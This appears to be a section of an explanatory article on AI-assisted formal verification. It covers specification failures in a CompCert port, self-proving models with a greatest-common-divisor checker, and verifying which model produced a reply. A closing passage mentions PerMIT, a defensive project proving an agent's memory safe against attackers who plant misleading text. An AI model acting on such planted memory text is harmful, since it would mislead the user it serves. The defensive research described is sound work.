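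### How often machine-written specifications fail

In the CompCert port, agents translated the definitions and theorem statements from Rocq to Lean before they began most of the proofs. Other agents then compared the translations with the originals and found that 1,091 theorem statements had become "True". Lean had compiled them all without an error because "True" is a valid statement, and each could have been proved in one step.

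That was a translation from one formal language to another, so the intended meaning was already exact. Starting from an English description is harder. In Verina's 2025 tests, the best model wrote a specification that accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one for only about half the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but a team would need a very low failure rate before it could stop reading the models' specifications, because the uncertainties add up across many specifications.

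Several methods catch some of these failures before anyone relies on the proof:

- *Audit the statements first.* Wang, Chen and colleagues completed 11 broad rounds of review. Doing this early saves effort, because a mistake in a shared definition spreads to every proof that uses it.
- *Run the specification.* They also ran 202 functions from their definitions on 37.4 million inputs and got exactly the same results as the original CompCert. This works only if there is an original to compare with.
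- *Look for counterexamples.* The agents in the quantum cryptography project tested proposed formulas on numbers, where they could, before trying to prove them.
- *Put old bugs back.* Chaudhuri and colleagues reintroduced two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed earlier. In both cases their system proved that the altered code was insecure.

Reintroducing bugs is especially informative because it tests the specification and the processor model together. The distributed systems that still passed verification without request deduplication failed this kind of test. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were of known kinds.

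An audit by AI agents is cheaper than one by people, but it is weaker evidence if the auditor and the writer are similar models that misread the same sentence in the same way. Someone who knows what the software is for still has to read the final theorem, its definitions and the list of axioms.

### Checking each answer instead of the model

An AI system could also give a proof with every answer, instead of writing one proof about a program that people then run many times. CompCert already takes this approach with its register allocator, which decides which of a program's values to keep in the processor's few fast registers. Nobody has verified the allocator, but a small verified program checks each allocation and rejects any that would change what the compiled program does.

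Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, apply this to trained networks. Their example is the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers *a* and *b*. The model gives an answer *g* and two more whole numbers, *x* and *y*. The checker accepts if

*g* divides *a*, *g* divides *b*, and *xa* + *yb* = *g*.

The first two conditions show that *g* is a common divisor. Any other common divisor divides *xa* and *yb*, so it also divides their sum, *g*, and can't be larger than *g*. For 84 and 30, the model could answer 6 with *x* = −1 and *y* = 3, since −84 + 90 = 6. The checker would reject 12 because it doesn't divide 30. If the model answered 3, it could never complete the proof, because *xa* + *yb* is always a multiple of 6.

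In general the proof may be a conversation in which the checker sends random questions, so a wrong answer has a small chance of getting through. Let *s* be a limit on that chance. A *self-proving model* comes with two guarantees that differ in kind:

- *Soundness*: for every input and every wrong answer, the checker accepts with probability at most *s*, whatever the model does.
- *Success on average*: for an input drawn from a distribution *D*, the model gives a right answer and convinces the checker with probability at least β.

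Only the second guarantee depends on the input distribution. If the model faces unfamiliar inputs, β no longer applies and the checker may reject most of its answers, but the checker is no more likely to accept a wrong one. This avoids the dependence on the distribution that limited every earlier accuracy guarantee, but it sometimes leaves the system without an answer, so a system that has to act at once, such as a car, still needs a safe fallback.

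The small chance *s* adds up over many wrong answers, but in the common-divisor example *s* is 0 because the checker uses no random questions.

Amit and colleagues train such models in two ways. The model can imitate proofs that the checker accepted, or it can generate its own attempts and learn from the checker's verdicts. Soundness doesn't depend on either method being reliable, because it is a property of the checker.

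The same division of labour lets an AI system improve verified software that it didn't write. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours to make the Lean version of CompCert produce faster programs. The best result cut the running time of 29 test programs by 11.7% compared with the original CompCert, and Lean confirmed that the correctness theorem still held. A similar attempt on the Rocq version cut it by 2.3%, but each version was tried only once, so the difference could have many causes.

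### Which answers have a condition to check

Output checking works when somebody can state what a right answer is and the model can supply a short proof. This is true of theorems and of programs with good specifications. Sometimes the model has to add information to its answer so that others can check it. For example, a route planner can easily show that its route is 10 miles long, but showing that no other route is shorter takes more information. The planner can give every junction a number, so that the start has 0 and no road increases the number by more than the road's length. Any route to the destination is then at least as long as the destination's number, so if that number is 10, no shorter route exists.

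For many of the tasks that people give to neural networks, nobody can write a formal condition that defines a correct output. Examples include recognising cats in photographs, writing fair summaries and giving wise medical advice. A weather forecast has a clear condition, but the evidence needed to check it arrives a day too late.

It is still possible to prove where such an answer came from. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a protocol that lets customers of companies selling access to language models check that a reply came from a particular model. This condition is precise because the right answer is whatever that model computes. Lean has checked many of the protocol's soundness arguments, with no `sorry` and only the standard axioms. A customer could use the protocol to catch a company that secretly substituted a cheaper model, but the correct model's reply might still be false.

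### Proofs about learning systems

AI systems have already written some proofs about machine learning. ProofLoom rebuilt published theorems about training methods, and an AI agent helped write AI4SLT's 30,000 lines about generalization bounds. Both projects mostly concern algorithms and theorems on paper, not the software companies use to train and run large models.

Another project verifies the software around a model. *PerMIT* (2026) protects the long-term memory of an AI agent, where an attacker might plant misleading text. One of its Lean theorems shows that, under certain conditions, the agent's operations and replies are the same in two runs with different attacks, whatever strategy the agent follows. The proof therefore holds even if the language model is completely untrustworthy. The theorem covers a single user, and the paper's probability bounds have no machine-checked proof. Writing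 the proofs in Lean also exposed mistakes in the specification.

No published project appears to apply an effort like AlphaProof Code to the compiled software that trains a large neural network. That software would be a natural next target because the gradient formulas already supply much of the specification. Signal's code runs on an ordinary processor and works mostly with bytes and whole numbers, but a project on training software would need a formal model of a graphics processor, including how it rounds and the order in which it adds. TorchLean still has to assume that its code for graphics processors matches the definitions in Lean.
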